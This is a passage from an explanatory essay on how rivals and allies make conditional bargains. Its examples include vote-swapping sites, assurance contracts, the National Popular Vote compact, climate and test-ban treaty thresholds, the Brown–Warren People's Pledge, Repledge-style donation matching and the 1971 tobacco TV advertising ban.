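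Canada's federal elections agency concluded in 2008 that vote swapping was not illegal in itself, according to CTV News, but warned that someone might use false identities to trick voters into supporting a particular candidate. Global News' *Is vote swapping legal?* reported that the agency still advised against swapping in 2015, when a Facebook group promoted it to defeat the Conservative prime minister, Stephen Harper.

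In the United Kingdom, Swap My Vote's *FAQ* says its organisers know of no law against swapping votes, though selling a vote or forcing someone to vote a certain way is a crime. The organisers have an obvious interest in swaps being legal, and no British court seems to have ruled on the question.

### What later sites achieved

American swapping sites next drew large numbers of users in 2016. Trump Traders, run by a group of anti-Trump Republicans, matched third-party supporters in swing states with Clinton supporters elsewhere. Fortune's *Here's How Voters Are Trying to Game the Election* (2016) describes one such pair. Sophy Warner, a student in Ohio, preferred the Green candidate, Jill Stein, but feared helping Trump. She agreed to vote for Clinton, and Marc Baluda, a Republican lawyer in California who had planned to vote for Clinton, agreed to vote for Stein. By the day before the election,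 the site had matched 40,000 voters.

If votes were swapped one for one, about 20,000 of these would have been in swing states. Even if swaps had moved all 20,000 to Clinton, she would still have lost. She could have won by carrying Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, but she lost them by about 10,700, 22,700 and 44,300 votes.

The number who switched because of a swap must have been smaller, because some would have voted for Clinton anyway. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again. A Stein supporter who had already decided to vote for Clinton could sign up and get Stein an extra vote in California without changing their own vote. Most users might be like this, since somebody willing to vote for Clinton because a stranger votes for Stein probably cares a good deal about stopping Trump.

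Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, worked with Trump Traders to measure this. He randomly chose 500 of the 4,500 third-party supporters who had signed up in battleground states not to receive a partner. To them, it looked as if the site had failed to find one. The other 4,000 went through the usual process, in which users who got a match talked to their partner over Facebook. After the election, he asked everyone how they had voted.

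Among voters who were refused a partner, 25% said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 57% of those the site tried to match. Coppock had predicted a small effect, but the difference was 32 percentage points, even though only 37% of those the site tried to match said they had completed a swap. So about a quarter of these voters would have supported Clinton without any swap, and roughly another third did so because the site tried to match them.

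These numbers are uncertain because only 218 people answered the survey, about 25 of them from the group without partners. Allowing for the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 16 to 48 points. People who had promised to vote for Clinton may also have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't, though the survey was anonymous. Still, an effect near zero looks unlikely. The experiment covered only the swing-state side of each swap, and there is no similar evidence on whether people like Baluda kept their side.

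Coppock's estimate also gives a rough way to judge the claim, still made by supporters of swapping, that more swaps in 2000 would have made Gore president. If matching had the same effect in 2000, Gore would have needed about 1,700 more matched Nader supporters in Florida to overcome Bush's 537-vote lead. One site's post-election tally, based partly on estimates, put the Florida swaps from all the sites at about 1,400. Jones's letter may have changed the result, but only if, without it, the sites would have more than doubled their Florida total in the last week or so of the campaign.

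Swap Your Vote offered two safe-state votes for each swing-state vote in 2024 because too few swing-state voters were willing to trade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) explained that the site asked swing-state voters who opposed Trump but objected to Kamala Harris's position on the war in Gaza to vote for her, while two voters in safe Democratic states cast protest votes. More than 8,000 people had joined by the day before the election, and the organisers later put the total at 15,356. At two for one, that is about 5,100 votes for Harris across all the swing states. She lost all of them, the closest by more than 29,000 votes.

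British sites have published less precise numbers. Shortly before the general election of July 2024, Swap My Vote's founder, Tom de Grunwald, said thousands of people were taking part, according to Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to ‘Vote Swap’* (2024). The article's figure of 200,000 is the size of a mailing list the site shared with two partner groups. Almost all of Swap My Vote's users were on the left or centre-left, so these too were trades between near-allies. For example, a Labour supporter in a safe seat might vote Green in exchange for a Green supporter voting Labour in a seat that Labour could take from the Conservatives.

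De Grunwald mentioned one limit on such trades, which was that the Greens were seriously contesting only four seats. Elsewhere a Green supporter could add to the party's national total but not help it win a seat. Labour won by a landslide, so swaps can hardly have decided who governed, and there seems to be no estimate of whether they decided any single seat. The organisers closed the site afterwards and plan to reopen it for the next UK elections, according to Swap My Vote's *General Election 2024 is a wrap!*

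### A promise nobody can check

The secret ballot is meant to stop employers, landlords and party bosses from bribing or threatening voters, since they cannot check how anyone voted. For the same reason, a vote swapper who keeps her promise cannot prove it.

In 2016 a few American swappers took "ballot selfies", in states that allow them, to prove how they had voted. Canadian law forbids people to post photos of their completed ballots, as Global News' *Voters, beware* explained, and Swap My Vote asks its users not to take any. A photo wouldn't prove how someone voted anyway, because a voter can mark a ballot, photograph it, tell the officials she made a mistake and ask for a new one.

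The sites instead try to confirm that the partner is a real person. Swap My Vote requires users to verify a mobile phone number and encourages partners to tell each other why they are swapping. On polling day it sends them a link to tell each other they have voted, though someone who broke the agreement could click it too. In 2000, voteswap2000.com advised people to swap with someone they already knew and trusted, and Husseini likewise wanted VotePact's users to start with neighbours and colleagues.

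Not every site has verified its users. The Daily Dot found that in 2016 an app called #NeverTrump relied on users to state their own location and did not ask whether they were old enough or registered to vote. Its creator, Amit Kumar, said he didn't track whether trades took place. According to Romper, some Republicans urged Trump supporters to sign up and trick strangers out of voting for Clinton.

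Such a trick would have achieved little. An impostor posing as a Stein supporter in Ohio could take a vote from Clinton in California, which she was certain to win. An impostor posing as a Clinton supporter in California would persuade someone in Ohio to vote for Clinton. Balanced Rebellion was more vulnerable, because a keen Trump supporter in Ohio could pose as a reluctant one and take a vote from Clinton in Ohio itself.

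Unlike whips, vote swappers may never deal with each other again, and they cannot tell whether a partner cheated. When Coppock asked his respondents whether people on these sites could be trusted to swap as promised, only 54% said yes. Some of the others had tried to swap anyway because they thought it was worth the risk. Coppock suggests that a voter who knows her vote is unlikely to decide anything may enjoy making the bargain and then feel a mild obligation to her partner. That may be enough when a voter gains so little by breaking a promise, but it would be a weak basis for a deal between rivals who could gain a lot by cheating.

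## How do pledges that bind only if others join work?

A vote swap needs only two people, but larger bargains need many, and nobody may want to go first in case the others never follow. One answer is a conditional pledge, which binds only if others make or keep a matching promise. The threshold is the number or share of participants at which such pledges take effect. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract.

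### Ten neighbours and a flood wall

Suppose a flood wall would be worth $100 to each of ten neighbours. It costs $480, so six contributions of $80 would pay for it, and a smaller sum would buy nothing useful. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses, depending on how many of the other nine contribute.

| Others who contribute | Gives $80 with no contract | Signs an assurance contract | Signs a contract with a $5 bonus | Stays out |
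|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | −$80 | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| Exactly five | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Six or more | $20 | $20 | $20 | $100 |

Without a contract, a neighbour who gives when too few others do loses $80. With an assurance contract, she pays only if at least five others sign, so she can't lose. But if six others sign, she can get the wall free without signing, so each neighbour hopes to be one of the four who don't pay.

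The first row contains another weakness, which is that a neighbour who expects too few signatures gains nothing by adding her own. The economist Tabarrok (1998) points out in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* that if signing is even slightly inconvenient, everyone may stay at home because they expect the others to.

Tabarrok's remedy is for the organiser to pay a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people do. A $5 bonus gives the pessimist a reason to sign. It also prevents a stable outcome in which nobody signs, because any neighbour could collect $5 by signing. Leaving aside people who decide at random, the only stable outcomes are those in which exactly six sign, and then the organiser owes no bonuses. However, the bonus doesn't change the last row, so if five neighbours all hold out for a free wall, nobody gets one.

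Tabarrok deals with this by making the contract bind only if everyone signs. In his simplest example, from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project costs $800 and needs $80 from each of ten people. Anyone who signs gains $20 if the other nine also sign and gets the bonus if any of them refuses, while anyone who refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls the scheme a dominant assurance contract.

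The drawback is that one person can block the project. Someone to whom the wall is worth only $70 would refuse if he expected the others to sign, and the organiser would then owe the other nine $5 each, or $45 in total. Tabarrok also looks at an organiser who doesn't know what the project is worth to each person. If every value from nothing to $1 is equally likely, the organiser makes the most profit by requiring about half the group to sign. The project then goes ahead only half the time, even though Tabarrok assumes in this case that it costs nothing to build.

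His formula also implies that the organiser can't expect to raise much. If a project is worth $50 in total to a group of 100 people, it would bring in about $2 on average after bonuses. If it is worth $5,000 in total to a group of 10,000, it would bring in about $20. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives uncertainty about how much people value a project as the main reason to doubt that such contracts can raise large sums, since organisers can rarely find many people who are sure to value a project above some minimum.

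### From flood walls to rivals

Two rivals who want to stand down are in some ways better placed than the neighbours, because both have to join and neither can leave it to somebody else. With three rivals, the threshold starts to matter. In the contest for a prize of 100, three equal rivals would each spend 22.2 and net 11.1 without a deal. If all three halve their spending, each nets 22.2. If only two do, they net 12.5 each, and the outsider, who can spend freely, nets 27.9. If the deal takes effect with two members, each rival would therefore rather stay out while the other two sign. If it needs all three, a rival that refuses nets only 11.1, so it does better to join.

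Pledges between rivals are also harder to enforce. The neighbours' organiser can collect the $80 when they sign, but a company that signs a year-long stand-down still has to keep to it, and the threshold doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat once the deal is in force.

### "I will if at least three others do"

An assurance contract has one threshold for everybody. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, let each person choose their own. Everyone states how many others must contribute for them to do so too, and the mechanism picks the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose three members of a group of five will contribute if at least two others do, the fourth only if everybody does, and the fifth refuses. Only the first three then contribute.

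The rule about picking the largest group is essential. If all five say "I will if the other four do", their promises are consistent with everyone contributing but also with nobody doing so. Under the rule, everyone must contribute.

Conditions also let people offer more without risk. In the example with three contributors, the fifth member could change her pledge to "only if everybody does". She would contribute nothing unless all the others joined, and in this case her change alone is enough to bring in all five.

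Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested the idea on 195 people, mostly students, at Heidelberg University. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or put into a common project, and each contribution gave 6 points to each of the five players. A contributor therefore lost a net 4 points, while the other four players gained 24 between them. If everyone contributed, each ended the round with 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody did.

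Some groups could only choose whether to contribute, while others could set conditions for contributing. Both kinds of group contributed at similar rates in the early rounds, but over the last ten rounds, players who could set conditions contributed 93% of the time and the others 60%. In a second version, each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who these players were. Among the players who benefited, the rates were 81% with conditions and 53% without.

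In the second version, cooperation under the conditional rule broke down in the final rounds. Reischmann thinks some players tried to free-ride on a group that was already cooperating. Conditional contributions protect people from exploitation, but they also mean that one or two defections can stop everyone from contributing.

The computer carried out every pledge automatically, so the experiment measured only people's willingness to sign. It didn't test whether they would keep their word, which is the harder problem for rivals who have to police each other.

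A later experiment gave more mixed results. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let players pledge amounts in the form "I will give x if the total reaches y". When players knew what the project was worth to each other, they gave more than under ordinary voluntary giving. Nearly 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse. When players didn't know, voluntary giving did just as well. Rivals usually know little about what a deal is worth to each other, so the second result may fit them better.

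Refund bonuses also helped groups fund more public goods in a 2017 laboratory experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, cited by Cato Unbound. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) argues that in crowdfunding a bonus can also signal a project's quality to backers. An organiser pays the bonus only if the campaign fails, so one who offers it presumably expects to succeed. *Threshold Implementation with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets* notes that the better this signal works, the more reason organisers of weak projects have to copy it. In other experiments, Cason and colleagues found that bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate of campaigns at very low cost. It makes sense that paying people to commit early helps most, since nobody wants to go first.

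### The compact that needs 270 votes

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is the largest conditional pledge now seeking members in American politics. States that join agree to give all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once members together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

A state that did this alone could hurt the candidate its own voters preferred and get nothing in return. In 2004, California would have had to give its 55 electoral votes to George W. Bush, although most Californians voted for John Kerry. The threshold removes that risk. It also prevents states outside the deal from spoiling it, because 270 electoral votes elect a president whatever the other states do.

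Greene (2026) reports in *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here's How* that 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, have joined the compact since 2006. It is still 48 votes short of the 270 it needs, according to its campaign group, National Popular Vote (2026). In November 2026, Democrats won full control of Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which have 61 electoral votes. Pantazi (2026) calculates in *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028* that the total would be 283 if all five joined.

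To reach the required 270 electoral votes, the compact needs Michigan, Pennsylvania and at least two of Arizona, Nevada and Wisconsin, unless another state joins. The Associated Press' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) isn't quite right that if Pennsylvania and Wisconsin joined, any two of Arizona, Michigan and Nevada would be enough. Arizona and Nevada have only 17 votes between them, which would leave the compact at 268.

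Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, supports a national popular vote. Michigan's Democrats failed to pass the compact when they last controlled the state government, in 2023 and 2024. Arizona's governor has declined to say what she thinks of it, and a Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed it in 2019 because he thought it would reduce his state's influence. At the start of December, Rakich (2026) still thought the compact had a realistic path to taking effect (*Dems in Pa. and Other States Are Open to Neutering the Electoral College*).

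Democrats run all 18 member states, so the compact is still an agreement between allies, much like the vote swaps of 2000, and not yet evidence that a threshold can bring rivals together.

A state can leave the compact at any time by repealing its law. The compact governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of that year. Suppose the members held 272 votes, including Nevada's six, and Nevada repealed its law in the spring of 2028. The total would drop to 266, short of a majority, and the remaining members would choose their electors under their old rules that November. The compact would remain law in those states and would apply again if new members restored the majority.

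If Nevada waited until August, its withdrawal would not take effect until after the inauguration in January. The drafters chose this six-month period because it covers the campaign, the election and the electors' vote, when a state would be most tempted to leave because it might see that its voters' choice was about to lose.

The compact's text sets no penalty for a state that breaks its pledge during those months. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* argues that the compact is a binding contract and that the US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. Courts would have to settle this, probably within weeks of an election. Opponents may challenge the whole agreement before then. The law professor Derek Muller argues that it needs congressional approval.

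### A treaty with 44 vetoes

Michigan and Pennsylvania have something close to a veto because of how the numbers happen to fall. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, deliberately gives a veto to each of 44 states it lists by name. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and the treaty enters into force only when all of them have ratified it.

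The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only once all 44 countries on a list have ratified it. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to bind themselves while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India objected to being on the list and never signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 by 51 to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. That left the treaty nine of the 44 required ratifications short, though more than 170 countries had ratified it.

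The treaty has still been of some use. Between its opening for signature and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear test explosions, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations is already operating. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The strict threshold protected each nuclear power from being bound alone, but it also let any one of 44 governments keep the treaty from taking effect indefinitely.

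The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, used a softer rule. It would take effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first, no single country could block it. Then the United States, with 36% of those emissions, pulled out in 2001, and the rest could no longer reach 55% without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold based on shares can allow an agreement to take effect without one large holdout, but it may give the next largest much more bargaining power.

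### "Price carbon: I will if you will"

Each country was to bring a target of its own choosing to the 2015 Paris climate conference. Before the conference, the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Nature* that countries choosing separately would promise too little. *Price carbon: I will if you will* proposed that governments instead negotiate a common minimum price on carbon emissions, which each would accept if the others did. Each country could use a tax or a trading scheme and would keep the revenue.

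Suppose there are ten equal countries, and every dollar one of them spends on cutting emissions produces $2 of benefits, shared equally among all ten. A country acting alone gets back 20 cents for each dollar it spends, so it spends nothing. Now suppose all ten must each spend the lowest amount any of them offers. A country that raises the lowest offer by a dollar spends one more dollar, as do the other nine, and gets back $2, so it gains by offering more.

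A single price also makes matching simpler, because all countries can accept the same number. If they negotiate quotas instead, each country needs its own number and has a reason to exaggerate its baseline.

Unlike the countries in this example, real countries differ from one another. A country that received less than half an equal share of the benefits would lose from every matched dollar. It would therefore offer nothing, and the lowest-offer rule would reduce every other country's contribution to nothing too. MacKay and his co-authors proposed that rich countries pay poorer ones to join, but governments would then have to bargain over the payments as well as the price.

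*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) suggests a more flexible scheme, in which each country states the least it will do for every combination of efforts by the others. The mechanism then finds the largest set of efforts consistent with all these statements. Countries could contribute different amounts, and one reluctant country need not prevent the others from doing more. Someone would still have to make the statements binding.

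Cheating on a carbon price can also be hard to detect. A government could introduce the agreed tax and cut its existing fuel duties by the same amount, leaving drivers paying no more than before. The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that agreements that don't penalise outsiders tend to shrink until they achieve very little, and proposed that members put tariffs on imports from countries that stay out.

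A more basic objection is that governments may not be waiting for each other. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reviewed the evidence in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) and concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. They argue that the main obstacle is conflict at home between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies. If they are right, a promise from abroad would help mainly by giving the policy's supporters a better argument, and a government that blames foreign inaction may be making an excuse.

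### What else a pledge has to specify

Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. It set no formula for "comparable" or "adequately", so other governments could not know what would trigger the larger cut. The EU never adopted the 30% target.

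A workable pledge therefore has to define what counts as joining. The interstate compact does this well by counting a state once its law is in effect and has substantially the same wording as the others'. Restraint is harder to define than a law, which is a problem for the conditional statements AI companies have made about slowing down and for a proposed pledge among AI researchers.

A pledge also needs a deadline. The test-ban treaty has none, so a government can put off ratifying for decades without the treaty formally failing. Tabarrok's bonus could not work without a deadline, because the organiser would never have to pay it.

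Someone or something then has to judge whether the conditions are met. In the Heidelberg experiment, the computer did this, and it had access to every player's condition. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on bargaining between AI agents, notes that conditional commitments can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. It adds that the parties must reveal the rules they will follow, which may be impractical. A company might well refuse to tell a rival exactly what would make it speed up again.

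Finally, breaking the pledge has to cost more than it gains. If two rivals competing for a prize of 100 agree to halve their spending, a cheat gains 4.3, so a deposit slightly larger than that would deter cheating if the judge always caught it. If the judge caught only half of all cheats, the deposit would have to be more than 8.6. If the rivals instead agreed to cut spending by three-quarters, a cheat would gain 12.5, so with the same judge the deposit would have to be more than 25, which is what each side would have spent without a deal.

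## Have competitors ever agreed to spend less against each other?

In January 2012 Scott Brown, the Republican senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger for the seat, wanted outside groups to stop running advertisements about them. They could not order the groups to stop, so they agreed to pay a penalty of this kind themselves. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of 2010 had let such groups spend as much as they liked, as long as they stayed independent of the candidates.

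### The People's Pledge

Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012) reproduces the text of the agreement. Each campaign had to pay half the cost of any outside group's ad that supported its candidate or attacked the opponent. The money went to a charity of the opponent's choice, within three days of the campaign learning the ad's cost and buyer. The pledge covered television, radio and the internet, and it treated political parties as outside groups. The candidates also asked stations to reject such ads, which stations are free to do.

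The outside groups had not signed the pledge, but it made each group's ads expensive for the candidate the group wanted to win. Brown and Warren wrote to the groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help."

Whether that was literally true depends on how much a campaign's own dollar is worth compared with a group's. Suppose a group spends $1 million attacking Brown. Warren gains $1 million in ads and loses $500,000 of her own money, so she still comes out ahead if both are equally useful to her, dollar for dollar. She is worse off only if one of her own dollars is worth more than two of the group's. That is quite possible, because a campaign chooses its own message, and in the weeks before an election federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates. Her money was also harder to replace. No donor could give her more than $2,500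 per election, so she would have needed 200 maximum donations to replace $500,000, while the group could have raised its $1 million from one person.

Brown had to pay for two sets of ads. The first were online ads supporting him, posted by a group called the Coalition of Americans for Political Equality. He owed nearly $337 for them but agreed to give $1,000, according to CBS News' *Brown Agrees To Donate $1K To Autism Over PAC Ad*. Radio ads by the oil industry's lobby then cost him another $34,545. Warren chose the Autism Consortium, a Boston charity, to receive the money, and Brown delivered a cheque for the whole $35,545 by hand, according to ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012). The campaigns also strengthened the pledge's coverage of "issue ads", which discuss a policy without telling anyone how to vote. These seem to have been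 the only payments made under the pledge.

Bierman (2012), in *Warren, Brown's pledge on third-party ads holds*, reports that Brown's promptness helped persuade people that the candidates were serious about the pledge. He also explains why both still wanted it in August. Warren was new to politics and feared attacks before voters knew her. Brown feared the liberal groups that had made her election their priority. According to party officials, outside groups had already spent about $3 million on ads against him and more than $1.6 million on ads against her. The two were level in the polls, and both could afford to fill the airwaves without outside help. Their consultants also had no reason to object, since they earn commissions on the ads a campaign buys.

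The penalty also means that a group could hurt a candidate by pretending to support him. In Missouri that year, a Democratic group ran an ad that seemed to favour Todd Akin, a Republican it thought would be easy to beat. Under a People's Pledge, Akin would have had to pay half the ad's cost. Nobody seems to have tried this in Massachusetts.

### Did the pledge reduce spending?

In *A Plea for A Pledge*, Common Cause, which campaigns against big money in politics, compared the Massachusetts race with three other close Senate races of 2012, in Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin. It found that outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in Massachusetts and an average of 57% in the other three. Negative ads made up 36% of television ads in Massachusetts and 84% in the other three. Groups that don't disclose their donors spent $3.3 million in Massachusetts and between $13.6 million and $19.8 million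 in each of the other states.

The difference in outside spending is too big to attribute to chance, and Miller (2013), in *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending*, reports that outside groups ran no television ads after the candidates signed. But Common Cause was promoting the pledge when it published these figures, and the comparison group was only three races. Brown and Warren were also unusually evenly matched and unusually rich.

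The figures on negative ads are harder to interpret. Common Cause says that in the other three races, outside groups outspent the candidates by 34% on average, and more than 95% of the groups' ads were negative. If the number of ads was proportional to spending, 60% to 70% of the candidates' own ads in those states must have been negative too. Removing the groups' ads would therefore have lowered the negative share only to that level, still far above the 36% in Massachusetts. Perhaps Brown and Warren were more careful because voters would blame them for every attack, as Bierman suggests, or perhaps they would have run milder campaigns anyway.

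Total spending in Massachusetts looks no lower than in Virginia. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Sidebar* (2014), Brown and Warren spent more than $77 million between them and outside groups spent just over $8 million, for a total of about $85 million. In Virginia, outside groups spent more than $52 million, or 62% of all spending, which puts the total at about $84 million. Supporters who wanted to pay for ads in Massachusetts had to give to the campaigns, which bought the ads.

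Outside groups also shifted to campaigning that the pledge did not cover. American Crossroads, a Republican group, spent $637,000 on automated phone calls against Warren in the last month. A super PAC funded by an energy company spent nearly $900,000 on letters supporting Brown, and the US Chamber of Commerce spent $400,000 on mail. On Warren's side, the League of Conservation Voters spent $1.1 million on mail and turning out voters, and labour unions spent a similar amount. These sums are small beside Virginia's $52 million, so phone calls and letters did not replace the missing television ads, though the candidates' own ads did.

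Ray La Raja, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, doubted that the pledge had made any difference and thought the candidates had known it wouldn't. His judgment seems too harsh if the aim was to make candidates answer for what voters saw, but the pledge did fail as a way for rivals to save money.

### Why later candidates refused

When Massachusetts held another Senate election in 2013, two Democrats, Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, signed a pledge for their primary and extended it to direct mail. Outside groups began spending anyway, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Massachusetts outside money pledge unraveling* (2013). Markey won and offered a pledge to his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, who turned it down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* then described a blitz of negative ads paid for by outsiders. Truthout's *Public Citizen and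 Common Cause Call on Candidates to Reject Outside Spending* reported that the two campaign groups also wrote to primary winners in 11 states asking them to take the pledge, but the letters had little effect.

In 2014 Brown ran for the Senate again, this time in New Hampshire against the Democratic incumbent, Jeanne Shaheen. She proposed a pledge like the one he took credit for inventing, and he refused, calling her offer "self-serving and hypocritical." He was now the challenger and trailed by 8 to 10 points. Shaheen had $3.4 million in the bank at the end of 2013, and his political committee had about $154,000.

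Under Tullock's formula, Brown would have about a 4% chance of winning if the candidates spent only those sums. If outside groups then spent $5 million on each side, his chance would rise to 38%, even though the dollar gap between the two would stay the same. A pledge that removes equal amounts of outside money therefore hurts the poorer candidate. These odds shouldn't be taken literally, since Brown would have raised more himself, but they fit the Republican consultant Rick Wilson's view that outside money helps challengers compete with well-funded incumbents. John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that outside ads inform voters. If so, the public also loses something when rivals agree to cancel them.

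The Democratic National Committee, which runs the national party, announced in November 2026 that candidates in its 2028 presidential primaries will be barred from the party's debates unless they sign a "Fair Campaign Practices" pledge. Those who sign must disavow any super PAC, or any group with undisclosed donors, that advertises for them or against their Democratic opponents. The pledge covers television, radio, digital, billboard and mail ads, according to Greenwood (2026) in *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*.

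Candidates, particularly unknown ones, gain a lot from a debate, so most will probably sign. But Brown lost money whenever somebody advertised for him, whereas a candidate in 2028 only has to denounce the ad. Schneid (2026) points out in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* that the groups can keep spending; the candidate can still benefit from the ads. Groups can also help in ways other than advertising. In the 2024 Republican primaries, the main super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis ran his door-knocking in Iowa and held events with him as a "special guest". Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, raised the problem that candidates rich enough to pay for their own campaigns give up nothing by signing.

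### Repledge and its successors

Donors to rival candidates can agree to cancel out their donations without asking the candidates. Eric Zolt, a law professor in Los Angeles, and two colleagues founded a company called Repledge to arrange this, which lets strangers make a version of Ord's moral trade. Suppose its members pledge $1,000 to one presidential candidate and $700 to the other. Repledge sends the matching $700 from each side, $1,400 in total, to charities the members have chosen. The first candidate gets the remaining $300 and the second gets nothing, so the first keeps the same $300 lead.

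If ten people each pledged $100 of the $1,000, $30 of each pledge goes to the candidate and $70 to charity. Each round of pledging lasts one or two weeks. When members pledge, a payment company puts a hold on their credit cards and they cannot withdraw the pledge, so nobody has to trust a stranger to pay.

Repledge first asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, for approval in 2012. The FEC's *AO 2012-08 Draft* (2012) would have allowed the scheme, but a rival draft would have rejected it for breaking the ban on corporations helping people make campaign contributions. Neither draft got the four votes it needed. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported another concern, that Repledge might really be a fundraising device, since unmatched money went to a candidate.

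Zolt applied again, and in November 2015 the Federal Election Commission approved the plan in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). The Commission reasoned that a pledge is a conditional promise and becomes a contribution only when the money goes to a candidate. Repledge could pair two opponents because it would treat them identically and fix the matching rule in advance. It would also publish the totals so members could check the arithmetic.

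Even so, Repledge never got beyond testing. Its founders told Eric Neyman, a graduate student who wanted to revive the idea, that the political parties would very likely sue anyone who took money away from them, and that the FEC's opinion left room for argument. Neyman recounts in *Getting money out of politics and into charity* that they put the cost of building such a platform at about $250,000.

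Neyman and two students called their version Pact. They bought the email addresses of several thousand campaign donors and wrote to about 2,000 of them. Five answered the survey, all Democrats, and only one both liked the idea and wanted to hear when Pact was ready to take money. Neyman had calculated in *Status update* that they needed one in 400. Cold emails are a poor test of demand, but a platform that cancels Democratic money against Republican money can't start without Republicans. Pact later ended, mostly because it was nobody's first priority, according to a comment from the project under *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a discussion of another such platform. Somebody tries to build one about once a year. A newer attempt, DuelGood, matches donors to opposing causes, such as Planned Parenthood and the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, and sends both gifts to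 charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for those that do the most good per dollar.

### Money that was never going to a campaign

A credit card hold proves that a donor has $100. It can't prove that the donor would have given it to a politician.

In the example of $1,000 against $700, suppose a woman who cares only about charity was going to give $100 to a hospital. She instead pledges it to the second candidate and names the hospital as her charity. Because her side has pledged less, all its pledges are matched, so there is no risk that her money will reach a politician. The first candidate now gets $200 instead of $300, while the second still gets nothing, so the first side loses $100 of campaigning without its opponents giving up any. That $100 goes to charity, in addition to her own.

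A commenter on DuelGood's *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell* argued that this could drive honest donors away, because cheats have more reason to join. The arithmetic supports this. If money is equally effective on each side, a committed partisan who has $100 cancelled instead of donating it directly gains only the good the charities do. Her candidate is no better off, and is worse off if the person on the other side was bluffing.

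Neyman suggests sending half of every matched pledge to the candidate anyway. At most $50 of the woman's money and $50 of somebody else's would then go to charity, no more than if she had given her $100 to the hospital. But honest donors could cancel only half their money. The remedy also wouldn't stop someone who cares mainly about charity but slightly prefers one candidate. And a donor whose pledge has been cancelled can still give another $100 to a super PAC.

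### The end of cigarette advertising on American television

American cigarette companies stopped competing on television, but it took a law. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, ruled that stations carrying cigarette ads must also give free airtime to the case against smoking. Stations then showed roughly one health message for every three cigarette ads. Early in 1969 the commission proposed banning the ads.

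That July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee on the industry's behalf that the cigarette companies would stop advertising on television and radio together. They would do so by the end of 1969 if broadcasters released them from their contracts, and by September 1970 in any case. A company that stopped alone would have lost customers to the others. Cullman asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, because an agreement between competitors not to advertise could be illegal. Several technology companies later got into antitrust trouble for agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

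Broadcasters, who earned more than $200 million a year from cigarette ads, wanted to phase them out over several years. Congress banned the ads instead of granting the tobacco companies an antitrust exemption. The ban took effect on 2 January 1971, so the companies could run a last round of ads during the New Year's Day football games.

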